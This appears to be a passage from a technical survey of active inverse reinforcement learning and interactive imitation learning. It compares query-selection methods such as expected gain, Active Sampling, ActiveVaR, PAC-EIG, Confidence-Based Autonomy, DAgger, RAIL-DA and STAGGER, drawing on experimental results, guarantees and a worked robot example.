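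### The 2011 comparison

Cohn and colleagues compared Active Sampling with expected gain in their 2011 paper. Both methods used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to update the posterior, so they differed only in how they chose questions.

The first test was Puddle World, the 21-by-21 grid with two patches. Each patch can lie at any of 25 positions and either attract or repel, which gives 25 × 25 × 2 × 2 = 2,500 reward functions. Moves are deterministic, and the agent starts in a corner and acts indefinitely. In each trial, the experimenters drew one of these reward functions at random, let the agent ask up to five action queries, and measured its policy loss after each answer.

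They repeated the test with four discount factors, which changed what the agent needed to know.

| Discount factor | Weight of the first 40 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% | Expected gain wins throughout, and Active Sampling does about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | 98.5% | Expected gain wins the first four queries |
| 0.99 | 33% | Expected gain wins the first query, and Active Sampling wins the fourth and fifth |
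| 0.999 | 4% | Expected gain wins clearly |

Forty steps are enough to cross the grid from corner to corner, so the middle column shows how much of the agent's total discounted reward depends on the journey rather than on where it ends up.

At a discount factor of 0.2, a reward five steps away is worth about 0.0003 times as much as an immediate one, so the useful questions are about states near the start. Expected gain identifies these questions because it is calculated from the value at the start state. Active Sampling selects states where there is disagreement, regardless of their distance from the start.

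With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent loses little reward by brushing against a repelling patch compared with what it collects by hovering near an attracting one for the rest of the task. Expected gain therefore focuses its questions on finding the best place to stay, while Active Sampling still spreads its questions over both patches. Cohn and colleagues had instead expected the advantage of expected gain to keep shrinking as the discount factor approached 1.

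At a discount factor of 0.99, the path and the destination both matter, so no part of the grid is especially important and Active Sampling is hurt less by treating all parts evenly. This explains why the gap narrows, but not why Active Sampling eventually performs better. Both methods look only one question ahead. Expected gain is optimal for the first question, and it had the best result after one question at all four discount factors, but choosing the best single question each time does not necessarily produce the best sequence.

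The second test was a driving simulator in which the agent drives through traffic by moving left, moving right or staying in its lane. It knows the penalty for driving on the shoulder and has to learn which of 1,000 settings describes the operator's feelings about colliding, tailgating and trailing another car. The agent asks all its questions before it starts to drive, so the experimenters averaged policy loss over possible starting states. The other cars' speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, and each method scored and chose from a random sample of them.

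Active Sampling scored a question about 200 times faster than expected gain, which requires working out a policy for each possible answer. This was true even though both methods had the value functions for the 1,000 settings stored in advance. When the agent had only a short time to choose one question, Active Sampling found a better one because it could search a much larger sample of states. It didn't improve with more time, since a larger sample contains states that are more uncertain but not necessarily more valuable to ask about. Expected gain kept improving and overtook Active Sampling once the agent had about 3 seconds to choose.

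Cohn and colleagues then combined Active Sampling with expected gain. Their hybrid ranks 16 random questions with Active Sampling, calculates the expected gain of each in that order until time runs out, and asks the best one found. It matched or beat both methods at every time limit. A question can have a high expected gain only if its answer is uncertain, so it makes sense to rank questions with Active Sampling first.

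The hybrid also did well over a sequence of seven questions, with about 2 seconds to choose each one. In that time, Active Sampling could score 400 questions and expected gain could score two. Active Sampling did better than expected gain. The hybrid, which used Active Sampling to pick the best two of 16 questions and expected gain to choose between them, did better than either, and the filtering added only about 4% to the computation. An expected-gain agent with 4 seconds per question, enough to score four, had the lowest loss from the third question on, but the hybrid had a lower loss on the first two.

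Both tests used a policy in place of a human operator. In Puddle World it was the optimal policy for the true reward. In the simulator it was an approximation to the optimal policy and sometimes chose a worse action, so the agent used a finite α of 40. Cohn and colleagues suggest that a human operator could answer from a short video clip or an annotated picture of the traffic. The 3-second crossover depends on their program and computers, and faster hardware would move it.

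Melo and Lopes later compared expected gain with a committee and with their own method, which asks about the state where the weighted vote for the leading action is weakest. They generated random MDPs with ten states and either five or ten actions, and gave the agent 500 candidate reward functions, one of which was true. The three methods had similar policy losses, but expected gain took many times longer, so Melo and Lopes left it out of their larger tests. Expected gain had less opportunity to help by avoiding irrelevant questions, because the MDPs were small and had no structure in their transitions or rewards. Melo and Lopes also describe Cohn's score as an expected gain of information, when it is an expected gain in value, so they may not have tested quite the same rule.

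### Information about the reward, and the risk of a bad policy

Active Sampling measures uncertainty about actions, while Cui and Niekum measure uncertainty about the reward function. They also use a different kind of question, in which the agent shows the operator a stretch of behaviour and the operator marks where it turns from good to bad or back again. The marks divide the behaviour into sections, and every step in a section gets the same label, so one or two marks can label eight actions. To choose what to show, the agent predicts how the operator would label each step and estimates how far the labels would shift its posterior over rewards.

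In 8-by-8 grids with a simulated operator, Cui and Niekum compared a critique of eight steps with eight separate action queries chosen by Active Sampling. As expected, the action queries reduced policy loss faster per round, since a "bad" label rules out only one action while an action query identifies the best. In grids with 48 features, Cui and Niekum's method slowly caught up over about 15 rounds. When they counted the operator's effort instead of rounds, their method was ahead throughout, because a critique needed only two or three sections. That count assumes that marking a boundary takes as much effort as working out the best action in an unfamiliar state, which they did not test with people.

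The method is slow because it resamples the posterior for each possible label of each step. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) timed one round at 866 seconds. They replaced the information score with one that takes about 0.01 seconds and is measured in lost reward.

Their method, ActiveVaR, borrows value at risk from finance. The agent takes its current policy, usually the optimal one for the most probable reward function. For each state s and each reward function r sampled from the posterior, it computes how much it would lose by following that policy from s:

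loss(s, r) = V*(s, r) − V(π, s, r)

where V* is the value of the best policy for r. It sorts the losses for each state and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, as that state's score. It then asks about the state with the highest score and stops when every score is below a chosen limit. The limit can be a percentage of the best achievable value, so an operator could require the agent to be confident of coming within 5% of the optimum. Active Sampling has no comparable stopping point, since a number of bits doesn't show how much reward is at stake.

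Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between Active Sampling and ActiveVaR with a grid in which every route from the right-hand edge crosses a blue cell. After one answer, Active Sampling selects another state next to a blue cell to query, because the action there is uncertain. ActiveVaR selects a state next to a yellow cell, because the agent has to cross a blue cell whatever the reward for blue is.

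In 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than Active Sampling or random questions. ActiveVaR needed more critiques than Cui and Niekum's method to reach the same loss. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was small in grids with many informative states and large in grids with few. In one sparse grid, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

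Brown and colleagues describe ActiveVaR as the first such method to use the actual performance of the learned policy. The expected-gain rule already compared policies by their value, though it used the average loss rather than a near-worst case. Brown and colleagues discuss that rule but leave it out of their experiments because they considered it too slow for a robot that has to ask in real time.

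ActiveVaR finds states where the policy might do badly, but an answer there may not help. It scores each state by the 95th-percentile loss. The robot's policy could lose 10 if it starts from R, 4 if it starts from C, and an average of 4.3 over trips from the hall if it is wrong about both junctions. The robot asks about R because ActiveVaR scores each state as a starting point and ignores the 5% chance of reaching R. If only real starting points counted, the robot would ask about the hall. It would learn nothing from the answer, so the score would stay at 4.3 and the robot would ask about the hall again.

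The hall scores highly because its loss includes mistakes the robot would make later. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to this with a two-state example. The agent first makes a choice with a reward of 2 or −2, then one with a reward of 10 or −10, and doesn't know the right answer to either. With a discount factor above 0.8, ActiveVaR asks about the first choice, although an answer about the second would reduce the loss far more. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and it did well in their tests.

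### Information about the decision

A different remedy is to keep information gain but change what the information is about. Filstroff and colleagues choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about which decision is best. Let D be the best decision for a given patient. The learner samples models from its posterior, counts how often each option comes out best, and uses these shares as the probabilities of D. It then asks for the record that minimises

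Σₒ P(o | q) · H(D | q, o)

This is the entropy of D that it expects to remain after the answer.

The tests used synthetic data with four options, a partly synthetic study of 747 patients with three treatments, and real records of 606 people with suspected knee osteoarthritis, for whom there were five options for when to schedule the next follow-up. Over ten questions and 200 repetitions, the method chose the correct option most often in all three tests. On the knee data, the alternatives, which included uncertainty sampling and ordinary information gain, barely improved the decisions.

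These were one-off decisions, and the learner knew which patient it had to decide about. A sequential agent could treat its whole policy as the decision, but that wouldn't help the robot, which would still ask about R. The best policy depends on the right action at both junctions, and an answer about R removes 1 bit of uncertainty about that policy, compared with 0.72 bits for an answer about C.

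### PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues target the quality of each choice within a policy. They want a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that the probability of it falling short of the best policy by ε or more is at most δ.

The method starts from the regret of a single choice. If the agent's policy π takes action π(s) in state s, its immediate regret relative to another action a is

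regret(s, a) = max{0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))}

where Q assumes optimal behaviour after the first action. This removes the problem with the hall, because later mistakes no longer count against an earlier state. For each state and alternative action, the method sorts the regret into three classes:

- correct, if the regret is 0
- approximately correct, if it is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ)
- not correct, if it is ε(1 − γ) or more

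The factor 1 − γ accounts for mistakes adding up. An agent that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε in total.

Let E be the full list of classes, one for each pair of state and action, and let τ be the operator's demonstration from state s₀, which may be a single action or a longer run. The score is the information that the demonstration is expected to give about E:

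PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, answers so far)

To estimate it, the agent samples value functions from its posterior, works out the classes under each one and simulates demonstrations. It then compares how likely each demonstration is with and without knowledge of the classes. While learning, the agent takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

The guarantee has two steps. First, as long as no policy meets the PAC condition, there must be some state where a single answer gives an expected information gain of at least

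δ(1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

where |S| is the number of states and the unit is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The reason is that the policy's action in that state has a fair chance of being optimal and also some chance of being clearly worse than an alternative. A noisy operator would answer differently in these two cases, so the answer helps to tell them apart. Second, the uncertainty about E is finite to begin with, at most ln 3 · |S||A|(|A| − 1) over all the policies the agent might adopt. Dividing this total by the minimum gain per question bounds the expected number of questions.

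The bound is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 states and four actions, with α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion questions. It shows that the method can't get stuck forever, unlike the rule that kept returning to the jail, but it doesn't help in planning an operator's time.

Bajgar and colleagues present this as the first theoretical guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes had proved a different one in 2013. Under their conditions, which include a finite list of candidates that contains the truth, the probability of picking the wrong candidate after t noisy answers is at most

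N(1 − λ)ᵗ

where N is the number of candidates and λ depends on the noise and on how the candidates relate to one another. The number of questions therefore grows only with the logarithm of N. That result is about identifying the right behaviour exactly, whereas the 2025 result limits the loss and lets the agent stop at a policy that is good enough.

The basic form of PAC-EIG gives a mistake in a rarely visited state the same weight as one in a frequently visited state. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also propose a weighted version. It multiplies the regret in each state by the expected discounted number of visits to that state under the agent's current policy, then sorts the result into a class.

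The weighting made a large difference in their main test, a 10-by-10 grid with an unrelated random reward in every state and only two possible starting states. With one action per question, the weighted version had reached zero regret and met the PAC condition for ε = δ = 0.1 by question 50. The unweighted version did no better than ActiveVaR or information gain about the reward, and all three were well behind the weighted version. Lopes and colleagues had found no benefit from active learning with unrelated rewards, but here the two starting states provide some structure, since the agent can ignore any state that good routes avoid.

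In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, every state mattered and the differences between methods were smaller. PAC-EIG and information gain about the reward both had lower regret than the older methods except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. Each result is an average over 16 random grids with simulated operators.

Bajgar and colleagues also give an example in which Active Sampling fails. In the first of two states, the best action is certain but its exact reward is not. In the second, the best action is unknown. They calculate a score of 1 bit for the first state and 0.86 bits for the second, so the agent asks about the first, where it already knows what to do. This result depends on scoring uncertainty about the exact probabilities with which a noisy operator would act. The version that Cohn and colleagues tested scores uncertainty about which action is optimal, so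 the first state gets 0 and the agent asks about the second.

### How close these scores come to expected gain

Neither Brown and colleagues nor Bajgar and colleagues tested the expected-gain rule, so there is no measurement of the difference in policy loss between it and the newer scores. The robot's three possible questions still show how the calculations differ.

| Score | Hall | Junction R | Junction C |
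|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Active Sampling | 0 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| ActiveVaR, 95th percentile | 4.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Information about the best policy | 0 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| PAC-EIG, weighted by visits | 0 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Expected gain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Only expected gain puts C first. Surprisingly, the weighted version of PAC-EIG does not, although it accounts for both the size of a mistake and the chance of reaching the state. Weighting reduces the possible regret at R from 10 to 0.5 and leaves 3.8 at C. But the method still puts a regret of 0.5 in a different class from a regret of 0, whatever the cut-off, so the answer about R still resolves a full bit. Weighting excludes a state only if the policy never goes there. That was probably enough in the 10-by-10 grid, where a fixed policy with two starting points may miss most of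 the states. If the method merged its first two classes, a cut-off between 0.5 and 3.8 would make R irrelevant and the robot would ask about C.

The newer scores also don't measure whether a question is worth asking. With ActiveVaR and the PAC condition, an agent can judge when its policy is good enough, but not whether the next answer is worth 0.5 of the operator's attention. It could use the newer scores to shortlist a few questions, as Cohn's hybrid does with Active Sampling, and then calculate the expected gain of each.

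Information scores have an advantage when facts are useful only together. In the earlier example, the detour is worth taking only if a bridge is open and a gate is unlocked, and each question alone has an expected gain of 0. The probability that the detour is best is 0.25, which gives 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Asking about the bridge reduces the expected uncertainty to 0.5 bits, because half the time the robot learns that the detour is closed, and otherwise the detour has an even chance of being best. A robot that seeks information about its best decision therefore asks about the bridge, then about the gate if the bridge is open. At a penalty of 0.1 per question, this earns an average net gain of 0.85, which the expected-gain rule misses. At a penalty of 1 per question, the robot would ask the same questions and lose 0.5 on average.

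## Asking for the right action when confidence is low

An agent can learn to act for its operator without working out what the operator wants. It collects examples of states paired with the actions the operator chose in them, trains a classifier on these examples, and uses the classifier as its policy. The agent needs no reward function and does no planning, because it relies on the operator to have thought ahead. Researchers call this behaviour cloning when the examples are recordings of the operator doing the task.

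The agent can make an action query whenever the classifier isn't confident enough. This rule takes little compute because it needs only one prediction per decision.

### Two tests before each action

Chernova and Veloso built their method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, on this idea. The agent starts with no knowledge and learns while it practises the task. Before each action it applies two tests, and it acts alone only if the state passes both.

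The distance test catches unfamiliar states. The agent measures the distance from its current state to the nearest state the operator has labelled, and asks the operator for the right action when that distance exceeds a limit. Chernova and Veloso set the limit at three times the average distance between a labelled state and its nearest neighbour. A confidence test alone would miss some unfamiliar states. If the labelled states form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, where there are no examples.

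The confidence test detects ambiguous states, where the operator has chosen different actions in situations that look alike to the agent. A single threshold rarely suits the whole task. In one of Chernova and Veloso's illustrations, a fixed threshold left 28% of the points uncertain even though the classifier separated the two actions perfectly. In another, the threshold was so low that the agent would have acted confidently in a region where the two actions overlapped.

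The agent therefore calculates a separate threshold for each of the classifier's decision boundaries. It trains the classifier on some of its labelled states and tests it on the rest. The threshold for each boundary is the average confidence of the classifier's wrong predictions there. If the classifier wrongly predicted "left" three times, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the agent will in future go left on that prediction only if its confidence is above 0.7. If the classifier made no mistakes, the threshold is 0 and only the distance test can stop the agent.

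When a state fails either test, the agent pauses and requests a demonstration. It keeps observing while it waits, and if the state changes to one that passes both tests, it continues without an answer. Otherwise it takes the action the operator gives, adds the example to its data, and updates the classifier and thresholds.

Neither test catches mistakes the agent makes with high confidence, so the operator can also correct an action after the agent has chosen it. The agent attaches the correction to the state in which it made the decision. For example, an agent that has driven too close to the car in front learns that it should have changed lanes earlier.

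### The driving experiment

Chernova and Veloso tested the method on a simulated highway. The agent drives at 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, and can only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. It knows its own lane and has a noisy measurement of the distance to the nearest car in each of three traffic lanes. Even with the distances rounded to whole numbers, there would be more than 600,000 states.

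The experiment compared five ways of choosing demonstrations. All five started from the same 300 examples, about a minute of continuous driving, and the totals below include those examples. The collision rate is the share of time steps in a 1,000-step test drive when the car is touching another car. A car that always drove straight ahead in the middle lane would have a collision rate of 30%.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Final collision rate |
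|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses what to show | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asks, single threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asks, multiple thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Operator only corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Full method: multiple thresholds and corrections | 703 | 0% |

Multiple thresholds halved the number of demonstrations compared with a single threshold, even though Chernova and Veloso had picked the best single value by hand. But collisions persisted in every version without corrections, and adding corrections eliminated them. These collisions typically happened when the car merged too close to another and touched its bumper. The agent was confident in these decisions, so it didn't ask for help, and an operator choosing examples in advance could not easily anticipate these mistakes.

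Corrections alone also took 156 fewer demonstrations than the full method, but requests are still useful because an agent that learns only from corrections has to make its mistakes first. It had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full method. It also needs an operator who watches constantly, and Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the operator could correct accurately. In the full method, the agent's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, but corrections made up 73% of the last 100.

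One of the paper's authors did all the teaching, so the difference between 1.9% and 2.7% is weak evidence, but the gap between 504 and 1,300 demonstrations is harder to attribute to chance.

### Questions where no action matters

Cohn and colleagues objected in their 2010 paper that an agent may be unable to predict the operator's choice, and so have low confidence, even when the choice doesn't matter. Suppose every action in some state leads to the same next state. Any action is then as good as any other, but an agent without a model can't work this out, so it still asks if its confidence is low. An agent that uses the expected-gain rule would calculate a gain of 0 and not ask.

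The robot's hall is a state of this kind. Suppose the robot's classifier has a confidence of 0.5 in the hall, 0.5 at junction R and 0.8 at junction C, matching the probabilities in the example. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot asks in the hall and again at whichever junction it reaches. The junction answers gain 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1.01 on average and the two questions cost 1, so the net gain is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot asks in the hall and at R but not at C. Its net gain is 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.275, so it would do better never to ask. No single threshold nets more than 0.01, but a robot that skips the question in the hall and asks at whichever junction it reaches nets 0.51.

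Over many trips, the robot wastes even more questions in the hall. It stops asking at R and C once it has learned what to do there, but the operator's answers in the hall never settle on one action. Chernova and Veloso acknowledge this problem, using the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The operator picks a side arbitrarily each time, so the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps asking. They had already extended the method to detect conflicting answers and store them as a free choice between actions. However, answers can also conflict because the agent's sensors are noisy or because the operator sees something the agent can't. In those cases the choice may matter a great deal, and the agent can't tell from the conflict alone which case applies.

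A short calculation shows what the threshold leaves out. Suppose the robot is at a junction where its favoured action is right with probability c, and the right action is worth d more than the wrong one. A correct answer gains (1 − c)d on average, so asking pays only if

c < 1 − cost/d

With a cost of 0.5, the ideal threshold is 0.95 at R and 0.875 at C. In the hall, d is 0, so the robot should never ask. Chernova and Veloso's thresholds also vary between regions, but they depend on how confident the classifier was when it made mistakes, not on how serious those mistakes were.

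d is hard to calculate because it requires a model, a prior over rewards and a planner that can handle the number of states. Confidence-Based Autonomy needs none of these, so it could run on the highway without anyone specifying how cars move or how bad a collision is. The agent also asks at the right time without planning, because it asks about a state only when it is already there. If the robot's trip had no hall, a threshold of 0.9 would earn the full 0.51.

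### States the operator never visits

Behaviour cloning also suffers from the compounding mistakes described earlier, because the agent's first mistake can take it to a state that the operator's runs don't cover.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) demonstrated the problem with two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, they trained a steering policy on laps driven by a person. Training on more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the operator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The agent sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there because it had no example of how to get unstuck.

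In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the agent first trains a policy on the operator's runs. It then performs the task with that policy, and the operator labels every state the agent visits with the action they would have taken. The agent adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the process. The data gradually come to include the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to.

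In the kart race, DAgger's policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. SMILe, an earlier method that also collects data while the learner is partly in control, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's best version travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 units long. The policy trained only on the operator's runs stopped improving far earlier.

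Ross and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let ε be the fraction of mistakes the policy makes in the states it visits itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps, the policy loss is then at most

uTε

This follows from starting with a run controlled entirely by the operator and handing control to the agent one step at a time. Each extra step adds at most u to the loss, and only when the agent disagrees with the operator. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 2, the loss is at most 2. The older guarantee, which is based only on errors in states the operator visits, allows a loss of 100 for the same error rate. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a robot drives off a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

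DAgger collects labels in the states the agent visits but doesn't limit their number. Each lap of the kart race produced about 1,000 labels, and the policy had used about 15,000 by the time it stopped falling off the track. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labels in each of 20 rounds. Later variants such as ThriftyDAgger have the agent ask for labels in only some of the states it visits.

### Active learning on the agent's own states

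In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) aimed to reduce the number of labels by using standard active-learning algorithms. But, as noted earlier, these algorithms need a sample of the states that the operator visits, and collecting that sample takes a query at every step.

The solution is to generate the states by running the agent's latest policy in a simulator, which takes no queries. In the simplest version, the agent learns a separate policy for each time step. It trains the first on starting states, the second on the states it reaches by following the first, and so on. At each step, an active learner chooses the queries. The agent never needs more labels than an ordinary imitator, provided the active learner never needs more than an ordinary learner. But learning a separate policy for every step is impractical in a long task, and the agent has no policy for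 steps after T, the last one it trained for.

Judah and colleagues' main algorithm, Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning (RAIL), learns one policy for all steps. In each of T rounds, an active learner trains a new policy on the states that the previous policy visits. The initial policy can be arbitrary, so most of the states it visits may be useless. Its starting states are still the right ones because they don't depend on the policy. The first round therefore teaches the agent the right first action, which leads it to roughly the right states for the second step. The second round teaches it what to do in those states, and later rounds do the same for later steps.

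If the error rate in each round is at most ε, the policy after t rounds agrees with the operator for the first t steps with probability at least 1 − tTε. After T rounds, it agrees for the whole run with probability at least 1 − T²ε. A run with a disagreement loses at most T, so the policy loss is at most εT³.

This is a factor of T worse than the guarantee for ordinary imitation, so RAIL needs a more accurate classifier to guarantee the same result. To keep the loss below r, ordinary imitation needs an error rate of r/T² and RAIL needs r/T³. RAIL can still come out ahead because active learning sometimes reaches a low error rate with very few labels. An ordinary learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1 divided by the error rate, whereas in favourable problems an active learner needs only the logarithm of that number. The totals, without constants, are then

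T³/r for ordinary imitation and T · ln(T³/r) for RAIL

For a task of 100 steps and a permitted loss of 1, ordinary imitation learning needs 1,000,000 labels, while active imitation learning needs about 1,400. When active learning saves nothing, RAIL may need T times as many labels as ordinary imitation for a task of T steps. Judah and colleagues left open whether any algorithm that learns a single policy could offer the saving without this risk.

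### RAIL-DA in five tasks

RAIL discards its labels after each round, and it can spend many queries on states that only a bad early policy would visit. The practical version, RAIL-DA (for "data aggregation"), keeps every label and asks one question per round. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw five random resamples of the labelled states and train a policy on each.
2. Run the five policies in the simulator and pool the states they visit.
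3. Score each state by how much a committee of five such policies disagrees about the action, multiplied by how common similar states are in the pool.
4. Ask the operator about the state with the highest score.

While the policies are still poor, the pool gives little weight to states late in a run, because the five runs have usually diverged by then and only one or two of them reach any given state.

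These changes mattered most in a simulated bicycle-balancing task. When the agent asked 100 questions per round, performance fell at first, because the early questions all concerned policies that crashed. With one question per round, RAIL-DA reached the operator's level after just over 50 questions. Giving more weight to common states also helped in the bicycle task and two other control tasks, but made little difference in driving, where the agent can learn something from almost any state.

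Judah and colleagues compared RAIL-DA with Confidence-Based Autonomy and three simpler baselines. One asks what to do at every step of the operator's run. The other two treat all states as equally relevant; one asks at random, and the other asks where a committee disagrees most. The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a bicycle, controlling one unit in a five-against-five battle in the strategy game Wargus, driving, and predicting the pronunciation of words letter by letter.

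| Task | RAIL-DA | Confidence-Based Autonomy | All states treated as equally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Optimal after 30–35 queries | Fast start, then stops asking too early | Poor |
| Bicycle | Best | Slightly better than asking at every step | Poor |
| Wargus | Joint best | Joint best | Not tested |
| Driving | Joint best | Worse than random questions | Committee joint best |
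| Pronunciation | Best | Poor on stress, good on sounds | Fairly good |

On the cart, asking at every step took 100 queries to get close to the optimum. Many of those queries were about states where the right action was already clear. RAIL-DA's queries clustered around the point where the operator switches from pushing left to pushing right. In Wargus, asking at every step worked well for the first 20 queries and then stalled on an uninformative stretch of the battle. On the bicycle, nearly all the questions from the two baselines that ignored relevance were about a bicycle that had fallen or was certain to fall, as Judah and colleagues had predicted.

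Confidence-Based Autonomy did badly mainly because it became confident too soon. Judah and colleagues gave every method only the minimum data its classifier needed to start, whereas Chernova and Veloso had started with 300 examples. The method sets its thresholds from the classifier's mistakes on held-out examples. With only a handful of examples, the classifier may make no mistakes, and the threshold then drops to 0. More initial data improved the method in every task, but collecting it would have defeated the purpose of saving labels. Judah and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds and other ways of adjusting them, but none worked better across the tasks.

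The comparison also favours RAIL-DA because its crashes while learning carry no penalty. RAIL-DA needs a simulator that it can restart at will. Confidence-Based Autonomy can learn during a single continuous run in the real world, where avoiding errors matters, and a count of queries doesn't capture that benefit. The tests also used programs or existing labels in place of a human operator, and treated every question as equally hard to answer.

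RAIL-DA would not solve the robot's problem in the hall. If the committee's votes matched the robot's confidence, the disagreement would be 1 bit in the hall, 1 bit at R and 0.72 bits at C. Multiplying these by the chance of reaching each state gives scores of 1, 0.05 and 0.69, so the robot would ask about the hall. The weighting removes questions about states the robot rarely reaches, but not questions about choices that don't matter. Judah and colleagues suggest letting operators reject a question as "bad" when they have no natural preference. That would help in the hall, but only after at least one wasted question.

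### How many answers imitation needs

For years, the main theoretical reason to question the operator during learning was that losses from behaviour cloning could grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that recorded runs can do much better than this. They train the classifier with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the operator's action. They then bound the chance that the policy departs from the operator anywhere in a run, instead of adding up errors step by step. Suppose the operator always takes the same action in a given state and the agent chooses from B candidate policies, one of which is the operator's. After n recorded runs, the policy loss is at most of the order of

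W · ln B / n

where W is the largest total reward a run can earn. If each step earns at most 1, then W = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled so that W stayed the same, longer tasks did not produce larger losses.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interactive methods can't improve on this in general, even when the operator labels every state the agent visits. One exception is an agent that learns a separate table of actions for each time step. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has |A|^(|S|T) candidate policies, so ln B grows with T and the T² factor reappears. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists a matching lower bound for such tables, on the order of |S|T²/r demonstrations for a loss of r. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports,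 in its review of earlier results, that DAgger has the same worst-case bound as behaviour cloning in this setting, but a better one when the operator could recover from the agent's mistakes with little extra loss.

These results count whole runs, which is the wrong unit for an agent that asks one question at a time. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one of the visited states at random, asks for the right action there, and updates the policy before asking again. After m answers, the policy loss is at most

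uT · (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ, where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the operator then takes over.

An answer to a query may take more effort than one step of a recorded run, since the operator has to stop and consider a situation they didn't choose. Suppose it takes C times as much. With the effort needed for m answers, the operator could instead record Cm/T runs, and behaviour cloning would then have a loss of the order of WT · ln B / (Cm). Querying has the better guarantee when C is well below W/u. In a 100-step task with W = 100 and u = 2, querying would keep its advantage until an answer took about 50 times as much effort as a recorded step. If mistakes are irreversible, u approaches W and querying has no advantage even when an answer takes the same effort as a recorded step.

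STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several of four simulated robot tasks, using half as many labels. The benefit was smaller on the easier tasks. The operators were trained neural networks, so the experiments didn't measure how much more effort a person would need to answer a query.

Li and Zhang also show that combining recordings and queries can take far less effort from the operator than using either alone. In one example, an operator walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the operator never enters. An agent trained only on recordings gets stuck in the rest area because it has no example of how to leave. An agent that uses only queries keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge. But an agent that starts with enough recordings to cover the edge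 needs only a few queries to learn the way out of the rest area.

STAGGER picks its states at random, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the agent recognising which ones are worth asking about. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a rule for when to ask and allows the operator's answers to be noisy. Noise makes questions more valuable if the agent's goal is to match what the operator would do without errors. An operator who errs on one step in ten completes a faultless 50-step run about 0.5% of the time, so recordings may rarely show the states late in such a run. An agent that can ask repeatedly can learn the usual answer at each step and reach those late states itself. Sekhari and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed to learn from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the length of the task.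 This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, who compare the agent with the operator's actual behaviour, errors included.

Sekhari and colleagues' rule compares a margin with a width. The margin is the predicted probability of the operator's most likely answer minus that of the next most likely. The width is the largest difference, in the current state, between the predictions of the agent's model and those of any other model that still fits the past answers. The agent asks only if the margin is no larger than a constant times the width, when another plausible model might favour a different action. If the operator picks the better action 60% of the time, an agent with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7 would ask forever. Under Sekhari and colleagues' rule, the width shrinks as answers accumulate, so the agent eventually acts alone. On the cart-and-pole task, their algorithm matched methods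 that query at every step but asked far fewer questions.

When one decision doesn't affect the next, the number of queries is at most of the order of

n_ε + D/ε²

for any margin ε. Here D reflects the complexity of the possible models, and n_ε counts the decisions where the operator's true margin is no more than ε. The bound for imitation also contains such a count, taken over the steps of the path that an error-free operator would follow. The robot's hall lies on that path, and its true margin is 0 because the operator picks each action half the time. However narrow the width becomes, the bound allows for another question in the hall on every trip.

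## Asking triggered by novelty, risk or a learned rule

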